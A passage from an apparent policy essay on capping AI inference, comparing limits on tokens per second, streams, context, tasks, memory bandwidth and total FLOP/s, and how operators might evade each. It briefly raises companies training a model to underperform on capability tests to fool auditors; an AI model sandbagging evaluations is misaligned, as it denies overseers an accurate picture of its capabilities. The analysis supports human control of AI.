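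The limit would hurt long proofs and large programming projects most, because they depend on many earlier steps. It would do less to stop a harmful plan, since an operator who wants to break the law can easily describe one long task as twenty short ones.

Even researchers can confuse compute per token with compute per request. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defines inference compute as the compute for one request, and puts the optimal amount at about 10^11 FLOP for a model trained with 10^24 FLOP. At 20 training tokens per parameter, that model would have about 90 billion parameters and need 1.8×10^11 FLOP for a single token, so the figure seems to describe one pass through the model rather than a whole request. The paper's example of compute far above the optimum, 10^14 FLOP, is enough for an answer of about 550 tokens, or roughly a page.

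Aguirre's idea of metered inference avoids the need to define a task. A governor would license a fixed amount of inference, measured in time, FLOP or "possibly tokens", and the chips would stop when it ran out. If each licence covered only a small amount, the governor could turn off a model by refusing to renew the licence. Several governors could share control, with the chips requiring signed messages from a minimum number of them.

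This kind of licence limits the rate only if the governor renews it on a fixed schedule. Suppose 1,000 agents write 100 tokens per second each and receive a licence for 360 million tokens every hour. If the operator speeds them up to 2,000 tokens per second, they use up the licence in three minutes and then have to wait for the next one. Their average speed over the hour stays the same, but they can do an hour's work before anyone has time to respond. Chips can also count their own operations, but they depend on the operator's software to report when the model has produced a token.

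### Memory bandwidth

The US government already counts a chip's memory bandwidth in its export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export AI chips to China and Macau. They had presumed that they would deny them. Since 15 January 2026, they have considered applications case by case if the exporter meets several conditions and the chip is below both of these thresholds:

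- a total processing performance of 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second

Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. At 8 bits it is twice as fast, but the score stays the same. A rate cap could also multiply operations by bit length to prevent disputes about numerical precision.

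DRAM is the type of memory used in HBM. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that more bandwidth lets operators use chips more efficiently and run designs that need a lot of memory, such as mixture-of-experts models. Nvidia's H200 is below both thresholds.

An independent laboratory in the United States has to test a sample from each shipment and confirm the chips' arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connections to other chips. An inspector can therefore check these properties without knowing anything about the models that will run on the chips, which is a big advantage over limits on tokens, streams and tasks.

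But a bandwidth limit for each chip does not limit a stream's speed very much, because an operator can divide a model among several chips. A chip with 6,500 gigabytes per second has nearly twice the bandwidth of an H100, but by Erdil's simple formula it would raise the top speed of Llama 3 70B only from 234 to about 300 tokens per second. The export rule also counts only DRAM bandwidth, so it leaves out SRAM, which Groq's chip reads at up to 12 times the threshold.

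A law could instead limit the combined memory bandwidth of all an operator's chips. Fast streams in small batches and streams with long contexts would use more of the allowance per token, because they need more memory reads. The operator would adapt by using larger batches, storing weights in fewer bits and choosing compressed attention. Total output could still grow, because an operator that doubled its batch size with short contexts would generate almost twice as much text per byte read, if it had enough arithmetic capacity. The limit would also affect other work that depends on memory bandwidth, such as weather simulation.

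### Does longer reasoning undermine limits on training?

Ansari points out that existing compute thresholds don't cover inference. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, however much compute people later use to run it. Ord argues that growth in inference could "derail" this approach. He offers a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

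In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10^27. (The rule gives slightly less, 10^26.8.) *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*, a version of the paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), says more mildly that inference could "potentially undermine" training thresholds. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, also warns that models below a threshold could match the most capable ones without facing the stricter rules.

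Ruiloba Portilla tested this claim with public benchmark results. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget, and the gains from extra tokens eventually levelled off. He estimates that matching the gain from a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute, although his figures for the science test imply only 14 times.

This is almost exactly Ord's exchange rate, since 1 ÷ 1.4 is about 0.7. Ord and Ruiloba Portilla disagree about how far the rate holds. Ord's example depends on the rate holding for a 10,000-fold increase, whereas Ruiloba Portilla found a plateau in models from every period he studied. Ord names plateaus as the main obstacle, but expects developers to keep pushing them back. The benchmark data don't include repeated attempts with a reliable check, which can make good use of very large budgets. Training thresholds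 are therefore probably weakest for tasks such as programming and formal proofs, where software can recognise a correct answer.

Ord also objects to adding inference to a training threshold. Current thresholds identify models that might be dangerous, but a threshold that included inference would depend on how someone used the model. The same model could be legal when it gave a short answer and illegal when it reasoned for a day. This objection applies to limits on speed, streams, context and tasks, but it is weaker against a limit on hardware, because inspectors can visit a cluster.

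### Regulating capability or use instead

Some researchers would rather limit the capabilities or uses of AI systems than any measure of computation. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain for a fixed threshold. She notes that Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, a model with more than 20 times as many parameters. She recommends an index that combines several measures of performance, with a threshold that adjusts each year to the models released.

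Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also doubt that rules based on testing a model before its release are enough, because a model can become more capable later when people give it more inference compute, better tools or restricted data. They cite a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by combining many of its own attempts. They would keep the rules for models and add rules for complete AI systems, for the companies that provide them, for agents and for cloud services. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests that regulators monitor inference compute along with data and new algorithms.

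The AI Futures Project describes two rules that would target runaway research more directly. One would let companies use an AI model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier. The other would have independent assessors estimate the existential risk from each company and the government set a maximum, such as 1% per month.

These rules are closer to the harm regulators want to prevent, but enforcing them would require difficult judgements. An auditor would have to decide which activities count as AI research, and a company could train its model to do badly on capability tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect such training. It worries more that companies would put pressure on risk assessors, or that a government would use the assessments to punish a company it disliked. Compute rules apply to every company in the same way, and violations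 are easier to prove.

### The case for FLOP/s

A FLOP/s cap doesn't require a definition of a token, a stream or a task. It applies to all the operations used for latent steps, repeated diffusion passes, rejected drafts, input processing and every agent in a swarm. A developer can reduce the operation count with a more efficient design, but not by relabeling the same operations.

Inspectors can also work out an operator's rated capacity from the number and type of its chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, with a combined rating of 10^20 FLOP/s, is hard to hide because the chips alone draw up to about 70 megawatts. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) lists similar advantages: compute can be measured and detected, access to it can be denied, and only a few companies make the chips. It concludes that any measure of performance based on compute should include inference.

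The number has a precedent. Caputo notes that the US executive order of 2023 covered data centres with a theoretical maximum capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order did not prohibit data centres above that threshold.

FLOP/s still needs careful definition. Hooker warns that vague rules for counting operations leave loopholes that companies can easily exploit. For example, a law that counted only floating-point operations would miss a model that ran on integers. The US executive order counted both kinds for training. With FLOP/s, regulators could settle most of these questions once for each type of chip, whereas a token limit would raise new ones with each new model design.

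### Combining limits

| Limit | What it controls | What it leaves free | Easiest way to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per stream | Writing speed of each agent | Number of agents, model size | Run more agents, or reason without tokens |
| Total tokens per second | Total text | Model size, split between speed and copies | Use a larger model |
| Simultaneous streams | Agents running at the same moment | Speed, model size | Run faster streams and let agents take turns |
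| Context length | Text that one agent can use directly | Number of agents, model size | Keep notes and search them |
| Sequential tokens per task | Reasoning depth | Speed, number of attempts | Split the task |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | Speed on one chip | Number of chips | Divide the model among more chips, or use SRAM |
| Total memory bandwidth | Memory reads per second | Arithmetic for each byte read | Use larger batches |
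| Total FLOP/s | Streams × speed × FLOP per token | How the operator divides the total | Use a smaller or sparser model |

Combining a FLOP/s cap of 10^20 with a speed limit of 50 tokens per second would prevent very fast agents but still allow 10 million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters. Adding a limit of 1,000 streams per goal would allow at most 50,000 tokens per second per goal. The FLOP/s cap would then restrict work on a single goal only if the model had more than 10^15 active parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest example in the table of token limits. The cap would still restrict an operator with many customers.

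Limits on speed and concurrent streams would therefore provide most of the protection against a dangerous agent or swarm, while the hardware cap would limit the harm an operator could do by breaking those limits. An operator that lied about its token counts could run its agents faster than the law allowed, but it could not exceed the capacity of its chips. The hardware cap would have to be far below 10^20 FLOP/s to be useful in this way, because 10^20 FLOP/s is already enough to run 5 million ordinary agents.

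A reasonable compromise would be to apply the speed and stream limits only to agents that act for long periods without human approval. Chat services and translation could continue as before, and a programmer could still use a fast assistant while checking each change. But someone would have to define human approval, and an operator could meet a weak standard by paying people to click a button every few minutes.
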